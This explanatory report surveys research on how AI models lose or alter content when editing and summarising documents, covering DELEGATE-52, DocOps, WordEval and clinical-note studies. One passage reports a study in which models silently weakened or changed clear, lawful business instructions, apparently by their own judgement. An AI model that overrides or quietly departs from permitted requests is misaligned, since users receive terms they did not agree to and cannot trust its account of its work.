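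A summary can also keep a rule and drop its only exception. For example, a supplier may have to pay for late delivery unless the buyer has changed the order, but the summary leaves out the part about changed orders. The exception is a required item even in a selection task, because the rule means something else without it. A summary that needed 20 facts and kept all but the exception would have a plain recall of 95%, but it could still lead the buyer to claim money it isn't owed.

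Finally, the model may report that it left out a table, but in a long closing message that the employee never opens. This loss is not silent, though the consequences may be the same. The remedy is a shorter or better-placed report, whereas a silent loss requires a check against the source. A standing warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't count as a report, since it doesn't identify what is missing. A very long report is not much help either. To keep the expected share of missed omissions below 15%, the system that Bedi and colleagues built had to flag an average of 236 of the 359 source sentences in one set of hospital records, which is close to asking the clinician to reread the whole record.

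## What happens to documents that AI edits

The loss rates in the example report are invented. Laban and colleagues published measured rates in April 2026, from a test called DELEGATE-52. They gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields of work, had each model edit each document 20 times in a row, and compared the last version with the original. On a scale where an intact document scores 100%, the 19 models averaged about 50%. The three best models of that spring averaged 75%.

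### Edits that undo each other

Measuring what an edit has destroyed normally requires someone to prepare a correct version for comparison. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. In one example, the model is asked to split the accounting ledger of the non-profit Hack Club into a separate file for each expense category, and then to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the ledger it started from, so any difference in content is an error. If the first edit would destroy something the second one needs, such as the original order of the sections, the model is also told to record it in an extra file.

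The model carries out each instruction in a new session, with no memory of the previous one. Laban explained in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the models have no information about which half of a pair they are working on. The test therefore has no human comparison, since nobody can make a person forget an edit they have just made.

The collection contains 310 documents or small sets of files, about six for each field, and each comes with five to ten pairs of edits. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and all are plain text, including ledgers, recipes, subtitles, program code, crystal structures, and music notation. With each document, the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material. The model doesn't need this material for the edit, but it is included because real working folders contain such files.

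The researchers wrote a scoring program for each field. The one for recipes splits a recipe into ingredients, steps and tips, compares each part with the original, and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. As a check, they removed parts of documents and confirmed that the score fell at least in proportion. If s is the original and sₖ is the version after k edits, the score is

RS@k = sim(s, sₖ),

where sim is the scoring program for that field. A score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words have gone, because a single wrong quantity can cost a recipe a lot of points. When the paper describes models as corrupting 25% of a document's content, it means 25 points on this scale.

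### Scores after 2 edits and after 20

Ten pairs make a chain of 20 edits, and the researchers calculated a score after every pair. These are the results for six of the 19 models:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 91.5% | 48.3% |
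| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 45.6% | 14.7% |

The companies behind these models have all released newer ones since, so the table describes the spring of 2026 and earlier.

Results varied widely between fields, which the averages don't show. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with their files essentially intact. The researchers called a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98% after 20 edits, and Python was the only field in which most models reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. In more than 80% of model-field combinations, the final score was 80% or lower.

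In single pairs of edits by GPT-5.2, scores averaged 97.3% for science and engineering files, 91.5% for structured records such as ledgers, and 89.9% for everyday documents. Scores were higher for repetitive text and lower for ordinary prose, each by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers note that models also do best in fields where a program can check the answers during training. On this evidence, the tables in the example report should be safer than the surrounding paragraphs, at least if both are plain text.

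The kind of edit mattered little. Scores were slightly lower for edits that involved splitting and merging, sorting content into categories or knowing a file format than for edits to individual strings, but no correlation between the kind of edit and the score was stronger than 0.08. Combining several kinds of operation in one instruction had a clearer effect. GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0% on edits that needed one kind of operation and 82.6% on edits that needed five.

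### A few large failures

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% after the first pair of edits. If each of the ten pairs had preserved the same share of what was left, the final score would have been

0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%. The measured score was 73.1%, which corresponds to an average of 96.9% preserved per pair. The documents therefore lost less in the later rounds than in the first.

Part of the explanation is probably that some documents are much more vulnerable than others. As an invented example, suppose three-quarters of the documents always come back intact, while the remaining quarter keep 76.8% of their content in each pair of edits. The average after one pair is again 94.2%. After ten pairs it is

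0.75 + 0.25 × 0.768¹⁰ ≈ 0.77,

because the vulnerable documents soon have little left to lose. This is the same difference as between the two models with an 80% success rate in the earlier example, one of which failed at random and the other always on the same reports.

The test's design also slowed the decline. Each document had only five to ten pairs, so the later rounds often repeated earlier edits, which does less harm. When GPT-5.4 repeated the same pair ten times, it finished at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% on the same documents when the pairs varied. Someone who asks for 20 different changes could lose content faster than the main results suggest.

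The first round is therefore a poor predictor of the last. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but 16 points apart after 20. The losses also continued past 20 edits when Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 for four OpenAI models, repeating the same pairs. The decline slowed, but no model levelled off, and GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, ended at 58.7%.

Sudden large losses caused most of the damage. A round counted as a critical failure if the score fell by ten points or more. These rounds accounted for 80.9% of the damage by GPT-5.4 and 97.0% of the damage by GPT-5 Nano, one of the weakest models in the test, with the other models in between. By the twentieth edit, at least one critical failure had occurred in 38.1% of the runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49.7% of those with Opus 4.6 and 55.2% of those with GPT-5.4. Stronger models had fewer critical failures and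 had them later.

The published averages also show that the damage was uneven. Across all its runs, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 26.6 points to critical failures and 4.3 points to smaller ones. (These totals ignore later recoveries, so they add up to slightly more than the overall fall in the score.) Since half the runs had no critical failure, the other half lost about 54 points each to them on average. Few documents can have scored near the overall average of 73.1%. Many were close to intact and many others were badly damaged, and a document that had survived several edits could still lose much of its content in the next.

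However, a small drop in the score can still be a large error for the user. The missing payment condition lowers the example report's fidelity by only 0.4 points, so a round with that loss would look almost perfect in these statistics. The finding about critical failures explains where points were lost, but it doesn't show that the remaining losses were harmless.

### Longer documents, extra files and tools

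To isolate the effect of length, the researchers took one document of about 10,000 tokens from each of five fields and made shorter versions by removing entries. They then had GPT-5.4 edit all the versions, this time without unrelated files. The shortest versions, at about 1,000 tokens, scored 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after 20. The longest scored 90.1% and 59.9%. The researchers estimated that each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. With only five documents at each length, the results are noisy, and after two edits the 6,000-token versions did better than the shortest ones. The trend after 20 edits is much clearer, but it can't be confidently extended to the example report, whose 18,000 tokens are well beyond the range tested.

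Including unrelated files had a similar delayed effect. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored 94.7% without them and 94.3% with them. After 20 edits, the scores were 77.8% and 71.5%, so a short trial would have missed most of the difference. Leaving the files out raised the final scores of the four OpenAI models in this experiment by about 3 to 8 points.

The result for tools is harder to interpret. In the main test, the models had to regenerate the complete documents. Four models also took the test in a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python. After 20 edits, all four scored lower than they had without tools, by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3% and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. The tools should have given the models an advantage, because they could choose which files to open and left most of the unrelated ones alone.

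The models made limited use of the tools. GPT-5.4 relied on a program for 45% of its edits but wrote the files out itself in 49%, and GPT-4.1 used programs alone for only 10%. Using the tools also took several calls per edit and at least doubled the input tokens. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't reliably write a correct program on the spot for every kind of file, and that when they can't, they read and rewrite the whole file. He recommended narrow tools for particular formats, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

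The experiment therefore does not rule out that patch edits are safer than regeneration. The harness had no command for replacing one string with another, so a model had to write a program to make a patch edit. The researchers had also excluded tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they considered these unrepresentative of what people delegate. A model with file tools may still regenerate the document, as often happened in this test.

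A small side experiment applied the same method to pictures. Nine image models edited six photographs from Wikipedia, and even the best model scored only about 30% after 20 edits. Comparing this result with text is unfair to the image models, because some of the edits can hardly be reversed. If a model repaints a photograph in the style of Van Gogh, even a perfect editor working in a new session could not restore details that the painting lacks.

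### Deleted or altered

The difference between weaker models, which mostly delete, and stronger ones, which mostly alter, rests on a simple count. For 38 of the fields, the scoring programs could count the main elements of a document, such as the entries in a ledger. With s as the final score, the researchers calculated

coverage = min(elements after / elements before, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

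corruption = coverage − s.

Suppose a recipe has 20 ingredients and steps in total, and the edited version keeps 18 of them and scores 70%. Its coverage is 90%, so 10 of the 30 lost points count as deletion and the other 20 as corruption. By this method, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano did, but 22% to 27% of the damage Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

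Counting elements can mistake one kind of error for another. If a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the number stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. The researchers also labelled individual failures by type, and found a difference in the same direction but much smaller. Deletion made up 28% of the failures of Opus 4.6 and 43% of those of GPT-4o. It is fairly safe to conclude that the best models of early 2026 altered or invented more than they deleted. It is less certain how much they differed from weaker models in this respect.

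This change can make a better model's errors harder to find, even when there are fewer of them. The researchers point out that a user may notice that a document has become shorter, but has to compare the versions carefully to find altered content.

General similarity measures don't help much with this either, and they can miss a changed digit. Laban and colleagues took 9,851 pairs of original and edited documents and compared their own scores with those from eight general methods, including counts of changed characters, overlap of word sequences, embeddings and ratings by language models. GPT-5.4's ratings came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the documents in the same order. But many pairs were easy to judge because the edited document was much too short or too long. Among pairs within 20% of the original length, GPT-5.4's correlation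 fell to 0.47, and the other seven methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.43.

Methods that compare characters or words gave low scores to documents with harmless changes in wording or layout. Embeddings and model judges tended to score damaged documents too highly, because the documents still looked much like the originals. The second error is worse for silent content loss, because it gives high scores to the documents that most need checking.

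### How much the test says about office work

*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, May 2026) explains the limits of the paper, which had attracted a lot of discussion. The follow-up describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool that doesn't measure task success or what users get out of AI. It reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits for the stronger models, and less than 1% on average for Python.

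One limit is that nobody looks at the document between edits. An employee who opens the Hack Club ledger after the third edit might see that a whole category of expenses is missing and go back to the previous version. This kind of review should help most with the large, sudden losses that dominate the scores. It would be less likely to catch a changed amount in an entry that otherwise looks right.

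The harness was also basic. Microsoft Research points out that commercial systems can add checking steps, specialised tools and human oversight, which may reduce the losses. That is plausible, but the note contains no measurements of such systems, so a buyer can't use it to judge how much of the damage a particular product prevents.

The test counts errors from both the edit and its reversal, but an employee who has a report put into house style doesn't ask for the old style back. If both halves of a pair did equal damage, the 94.2% that Opus 4.6 scored on its first pair would mean about 97.1% for a single edit, since 0.971 × 0.971 is about 0.942. The actual split is unknown because the researchers scored only completed pairs. Most of the edits also required more reorganisation than changing headings and fonts.

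Other features of the test could make the models look more reliable than they are. Its documents are much shorter than many office reports, and its instructions are complete and precise, while real users often leave things out. A model can also score well by doing only part of the first edit, because a half-finished change is easier to reverse. To see how often that happened, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. In 93.8% of them the models had attempted all or part of the instruction, so the models rarely cheated by returning the document untouched. But 16.7% of the steps were only partly done, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

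These objections mean the scores can't be converted into a loss rate for the example report, but they weaken comparisons within the test much less. The lack of review and the return journey were the same for short and long documents, yet GPT-5.4 lost far more of the content in the long ones.

### Agents and native Office files

DELEGATE-52 used only plain text. Native office files can also lose structure, such as formulas, styles and numbered lists, while keeping all their words. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The tasks range from a single edit to workflows that combine several documents. The researchers based the tasks on real requests and workflow descriptions but constructed the files themselves.

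After each task, a program opens the finished file and checks that its structure is right, the required text is there, and the parts outside the request are unchanged. An agent passes only if the file meets all three conditions. A human reviewer agreed with the program on 122 of 128 sampled verdicts, and when the researchers deliberately introduced 180 errors into 36 correct files, the program caught 174 of them.

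The best combination was GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, with written guidance for each file type, which passed 141 of the 210 tasks (67.1%). The same model passed only 29 (13.8%) in a harness that offered a fixed set of document functions and didn't let the model run its own programs. In a third harness, built around a command line, it passed 52.4%. Every model tested with the fixed functions scored below 14%, probably because such functions don't cover much of what the tasks require. A claim that a model can edit Word files therefore means little without the name of the harness.

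The written guidance contributed less. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 64.8% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code did slightly better without it (55.2%) than with it (51.9%).

Longer workflows were much harder than single edits. GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single edits but only 23.7% of the tasks that drew on several documents, averaged over all its harnesses, including the restrictive one. Excel had the highest average pass rate of the four formats on single edits and the lowest, 5.8%, on longer workflows within one document. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between parts of a workbook. A mistake in one cell or sheet can spread to every formula that refers to it, whereas the pages of a PDF are largely independent.

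The researchers sorted the failures into three types. In long-term state tracking failure, an agent makes each change correctly but loses track of the document as a whole. One agent edited pages of a PDF and left outdated pages in the final file or put pages in the wrong place. The most common type was a semantic verification gap, in which the agent accepts a result that looks right without checking how it works. For example, a spreadsheet had plausible numbers in cells that should have held formulas. In destructive editing, the agent damages the document's structure while making the requested change. A PowerPoint table looked correct on the slide, but the agent had not properly updated the table underneath.

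These types include many silent errors, but the pass rate doesn't show how often agents silently lose content. A task also fails if the agent crashes, runs out of time or produces no file, all of which a user would notice. DocOps also includes requests to calculate, write or format something new, so an agent that preserves every word but chooses the wrong highlight colour fails just as one that deletes a worksheet does.

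### Single commands in Word

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) separated these outcomes more clearly. It tests agents on 642 cases in Microsoft Word, of which 546 require one command, such as making a word bold or changing the numbering of footnotes, and 96 combine several. A program then checks the document's properties through Word. If an agent types bullet characters in front of some lines instead of creating a list, the case fails even if the page looks right, because Word doesn't treat the lines as a list.

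Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the eight agents, passing 87.1% of the cases. The others ranged from 44.5% for MiniMax M3 to 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Three people did the same tasks in Word and averaged 82.8%, slightly below the best agent. The gap was wider on the combined edits, where the best agent passed 84.4% and the people averaged 69.4%. The human average is only a rough guide because it comes from three participants.

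All eight agents did worse on combined edits than on single ones, by about 3 points for Opus 5 and up to 19 points for others. GLM-5.2 completed only two of eight cases in which the edits affected one another's layout, even though it had separately passed every component of all eight.

A user might not notice a failure when the agent delivers a valid document that is wrong, as Opus 5 did in 59 of its 83 failed cases. In the other 24, it delivered no document. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a third of all cases, but more than half of those failures were missing files or files that Word couldn't open properly, which are easier to notice. Among the valid documents each agent delivered, about one in ten from Opus 5 was wrong, compared with almost one in five from GPT-5.6 Sol.

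Park and colleagues examined all 59 wrong documents from Opus 5:

| Main error | Documents |
|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the right object | 23 |
| Wrong internal structure | 20 |
| Missing element | 7 |
| Change to the wrong target | 4 |
| Wrong content | 4 |
| Change nobody had requested | 1 |

The wrong settings included a different kind of shadow and the wrong style of footnote number. In one task the agent was supposed to colour the text in a diagram but coloured the shape around it. Some errors had no visible effect, such as an invisible character in the formula for a sine. In most of these cases the agent made the requested change incorrectly, and few of the errors damaged other content.

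That is encouraging for anyone worried about a lost payment condition, but WordEval isn't designed to settle the question. For each case, the program checks only the surrounding properties the researchers considered relevant, such as nearby text or the number of paragraphs, and doesn't compare the whole document with the original. The documents are artificial and contain only what the command needs. The researchers chose commands to cover Word's features rather than to reflect how often people use them, so 87.1% is not the chance that an ordinary edit will succeed.

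### Newer models

OpenAI's models went from 14.7% to 71.5% on DELEGATE-52 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Laban told VentureBeat that if progress continued at that rate, models would soon reach the top of the scale, but companies would still need tools for their own unusual data and ways of working. Someone choosing a system at the end of 2026 should therefore treat the paper's scores from the spring as a record of how AI edits can damage documents, and repeat the measurement with a current model.

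Evidence on models of late 2026 comes from a different kind of task. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as to draft payment terms that two parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or changed the request without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, and the highest rates among them were 13.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap was widest in human resources, where the rate was 66.7% for the two Claude models and 5.1% for the others.

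These models were writing new documents, so the rates can't be compared with DELEGATE-52 or applied to reformatting. The cause may also differ, since a model that loses a ledger entry while merging files has probably made a mistake, whereas many of the changes AlShikh found looked like the model's own judgement about what the document should contain. In either case, the recipient can end up with payment terms that read well but are not the ones agreed. Claude Opus 5 had the best result on WordEval and its successor had the worst result here, so skill at carrying out commands in Word is no guide to whether a model will keep to the terms it receives.

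## What summaries and rewrites leave out

Every summary leaves something out, so counting missing items can't show whether a summary is good. Measuring harmful omissions first requires a rule for telling them from sensible ones. Much of the research that counts omissions separately from invented content comes from medicine, where a missing fact can change a patient's treatment.

### When an omission is an error

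An omission from a summary is an error if it changes what a reader would conclude or do. To test this, put the missing item back and ask whether someone with a decision to make would now decide differently. Take two sentences from an invented leaflet:

```
Keep taking the tablets even if you feel better, unless you develop a rash.
If you do, stop at once and call your doctor.
```

A model condenses the leaflet's advice to "Keep taking the tablets even if you feel better." Every word of the summary comes from the leaflet, but a patient with a rash who follows it will keep taking tablets they should stop.

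The harm from an omission depends on who reads the summary and what they have to decide. If a summary leaves out an exception for patients who develop a rash, and one patient in 200 develops one, the summary is still right for the other 199, and most people asked to rate it would find no fault. An exception that applies to so few readers looks like a detail worth cutting, but it may be the most important sentence for them.

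Two omissions can also do harm together when neither would alone. If the leaflet repeats the warning on its last page, a summary can safely leave out either mention but not both.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) use a similar rule in medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, they count a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. They call the omission major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or care when left uncorrected.

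### Broader claims in summaries of research

Qualifiers in a scientific paper often state who took part, how long the study lasted or what the researchers compared. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether such limits survive. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including several versions of ChatGPT and Claude, of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They then looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in the originals and the summaries:

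- a claim about a whole group with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which makes a finding about one sample sound generally true
- a recommendation to do something

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses, but had no effect on their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarized the abstract's conclusion by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the body mass index result, which a doctor treating an overweight teenager would want to know, and added a claim about safety that the conclusion doesn't make.

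Experts had already summarised the 100 full articles, all from medicine, for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the researchers could compare the models' summaries with human ones. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, as in the experts' summaries.

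An odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, so it doesn't mean that the models made nearly five times as many broad summaries. If, for example, 20 of 100 expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 summaries in 100, a little under three times as many.

The errors also ran mostly in one direction. When ChatGPT-4o was given a plain request to summarise 100 medical abstracts, it broadened the conclusion in 48 and narrowed it in three, a less even split than random errors would have produced.

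Asking for accuracy made things worse. One version of the request told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and across the models tested with it, this nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Of the original medical abstracts, 20% contained one. The summaries compare as follows:

| Summaries with a broad conclusion | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
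| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that a warning against inaccuracy may backfire, like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception in the table, and in a combined analysis, none of the three Claude models in the study differed significantly from the original abstracts. A setting that makes a model's word choice less random cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

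These figures cover broadened claims, many of which would be harmless under the test for harm. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" rarely alters what a doctor prescribes. The researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true, only whether the original made them. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding baseline because specialists write it for other specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

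Peters and Chin-Yee cite a test in which GPT models misrepresented the news in 15% of their summaries, compared with 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Microsoft's Copilot and 34% for Google's Gemini. Misrepresentation includes more than omission, so these rates don't show how often a missing qualifier was the cause.

### Omissions and inventions in clinical notes

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It has to select what to include, because patients and doctors say a lot that doesn't belong in a medical record.

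Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations, using 18 combinations of instructions and processing steps. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were relevant but missing from the note. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript. The doctors rated 44% of the unsupported sentences as major, compared with only 16.7% of the omissions.

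The two rates can't be compared directly because they have different denominators, and a transcript is nearly four times as long as a note. Per note, there were 3.8 omissions and 0.4 inventions. A single invention was more likely to be major, but there were 286 major omissions in total and 84 major inventions, so a doctor using these notes would have encountered a major omission more than three times as often.

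Physicians who used an AI scribe with real patients found a smaller difference between omissions and inventions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, assessed 356 draft notes from their own clinics in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and inventions in 11.5%, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if it stayed in the record. Seven notes had an omission rated 4 or 5, and nine had an invention rated that high. In one of the worst cases, the scribe left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

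The physicians gave a rating of only 2 to a note that told a patient to take a medicine for one month, when the real instruction was to continue under a certain condition. This is the same kind of error as the missing payment condition, and how serious it is depends on the condition. The physicians also checked the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so the count would have missed any omitted detail that the physician had also forgotten. This may be why omissions were less dominant than in the sentence-by-sentence comparison.

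Summaries of existing records also leave out information. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. GPT-4 omitted relevant information from 47% of them and invented something in 42%, although individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten physicians' written comments on 147 summaries of patients' charts. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and inventions or errors five times. In one of those five cases, the summary changed the cardiologist's description of a narrowed heart valve from severe to moderate.

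Omissions don't always outnumber other errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video and sound to record simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 pieces of information, it left out 10 and got 36 wrong. Perhaps a model is less likely to skip something when it lists a name, strength and dose for each medicine than when it writes free prose. But one of the wrong entries recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, which is no better for a reader than leaving the allergy out.

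| Study | What the researchers counted | Omissions | Inventions or wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Errors per note, 450 notes | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with an error, 356 notes | 18% | 11.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries with an error, 100 visits | 47% | 42% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments on 147 summaries | 46 | 5 |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | Errors in 2,160 data points | 10 | 36 |

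The rows use different units and different definitions, so only the comparison within each row means much.

In Asgari and colleagues' study, the instructions made a large difference. An early prompt told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. A later one dropped that phrase and listed what the note had to contain, including drug allergies, quantities, and symptoms the patient did not have. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10. In another series of prompts, they fell from 61 to none. This fits the result for scientific summaries, where a general demand for accuracy backfired. Naming the items to keep seems to work better than asking a model to be careful, although the later prompt also changed the note's template and style.

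The fall to zero may overstate the improvement. The researchers refined their prompts on the same small set of consultations they used to measure it, so new consultations might have gone less well. They also all worked for Tortus AI, which makes such software.

### How people compare

Clinicians also leave things out. Fox and colleagues audited clinicians' notes on 53 mock consultations and found 1,030 discrepancies of all grades, of which 574 were missing facts, or almost 11 per note. An earlier study of the same collection, cited by Asgari and colleagues, found about four omissions per human-written note. The counts probably differ because one team counted more strictly than the other, so it is of little use to compare an AI omission rate from one study with a human rate from another.

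A few studies judged clinicians' notes and AI-written notes by the same standard. Asgari and colleagues asked clinicians to write notes from transcripts, then reviewed them the same way as GPT-4's. The clinicians' notes had fewer omissions but slightly more invented content.

By contrast, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found that AI notes were more thorough than clinicians' notes in an outpatient clinic trial. Assessors scored 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments, one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe. The AI notes averaged 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, compared with 3.94 for the clinicians' notes, but scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared AI and physician notes used to pass patients from the emergency department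 to another team. The physicians' notes scored slightly higher for completeness (4.16 against 4.00) and clearly higher for patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

The clinic scribe may have an advantage because it works from a recording of the whole conversation, while a busy clinician writes a short note from memory. A model has no such advantage when it and the clinician start from the same written record. This is a guess, since the clinic trial had only 18 pairs. A thoroughness score is also a weaker measure than a count against the source, because a long note can look complete even when it leaves things out.

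The most favourable comparison comes from Van Veen and colleagues, whose results appear in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries. Their models' summaries of radiology reports and other clinical texts were as good as those by medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Peters and Chin-Yee see their findings as a challenge to this result. Both findings can be true, because a summary can be better overall and still state its conclusion too broadly. The same checklist cites a review of 30 medical summarisation studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients.

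### When the request was only to fix the grammar

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied how models change existing text. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three of the smaller commercial models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked for five kinds of revision, including one limited to grammar and one limited to the most necessary corrections.

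One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the student's reason, which now favours the cars, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The edit also removed "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient introduction. Because the new sentence is grammatical, someone who reads only the result has little reason to suspect a change.

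The researchers measured change across all the essays by converting each draft into an embedding and comparing its position before and after revision. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. With that instruction, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Losing pronouns can mean losing information about who saw or believed something. In a witness statement, for example, "I saw the car stop" is a different kind of evidence from "the car stopped".

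The expert comments don't seem to explain the extra changes. A model given advice about an essay's evidence may act on it even when told to correct only grammar, but the shift in emotional language was larger without the comments. A more serious limitation is that embeddings respond to tone as well as content and handle some details poorly. The measured distances show that the models rewrote more than the students did, but not the share of essays in which a claim changed.

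The same team also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it write much of the text. The heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people without access to produce an essay that took neither side. They found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

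The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been more inclined to let the model write, and would have produced more neutral essays anyway. The result is a reason to check whether a draft still makes the argument its author intended, but it doesn't prove that the model changed anyone's position.

### When one summary feeds another

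Many documents are condensed several times. A team's notes become a report, the report gets an executive summary, and someone quotes the summary in a presentation. Each writer after the first sees only the previous version, so a qualifier dropped early stays lost unless someone goes back to the source. If each of the three steps keeps a qualifier 90% of the time (an invented figure), it reaches the presentation about 73% of the time (0.9³).

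In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, GPT-4 first broke the transcript down into a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. There were more errors than when GPT-4 wrote directly from the transcript, with major omissions rising from 24 to 47, minor omissions from 114 to 188 and major inventions from 4 to 25. Fox and colleagues had more success with a list of facts because they used it to check a finished note. When the list replaces the source, anything missing from the list is also missing from the note, and writing the note can introduce further gaps.

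In an official evaluation in Ontario, Canada, medical evaluators tested AI scribes from 20 approved suppliers on two simulated recordings. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 17 of the 20 systems missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both. Nine systems invented information, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

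The audit report's own chart shows only the six, under the label "Incomplete Information". In a later communiqué, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, says that 30% of the suppliers had "incomplete documentation or omissions". That is six out of 20, but the institute doesn't mention that these six failed both tests. A health official who reads the communiqué would think that 14 of the 20 products had captured everything, when only three had kept the key mental health details in both recordings.

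The evaluation had no human baseline. The suppliers generated and submitted the notes themselves, so they could have processed a recording several times and picked the best result. The C.D. Howe Institute adds that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

### Whether newer models leave out less

Most of the models in these studies are old. GPT-4 wrote the notes for Asgari and colleagues, and Kahl and colleagues examined chart summaries written by its original March 2023 version. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

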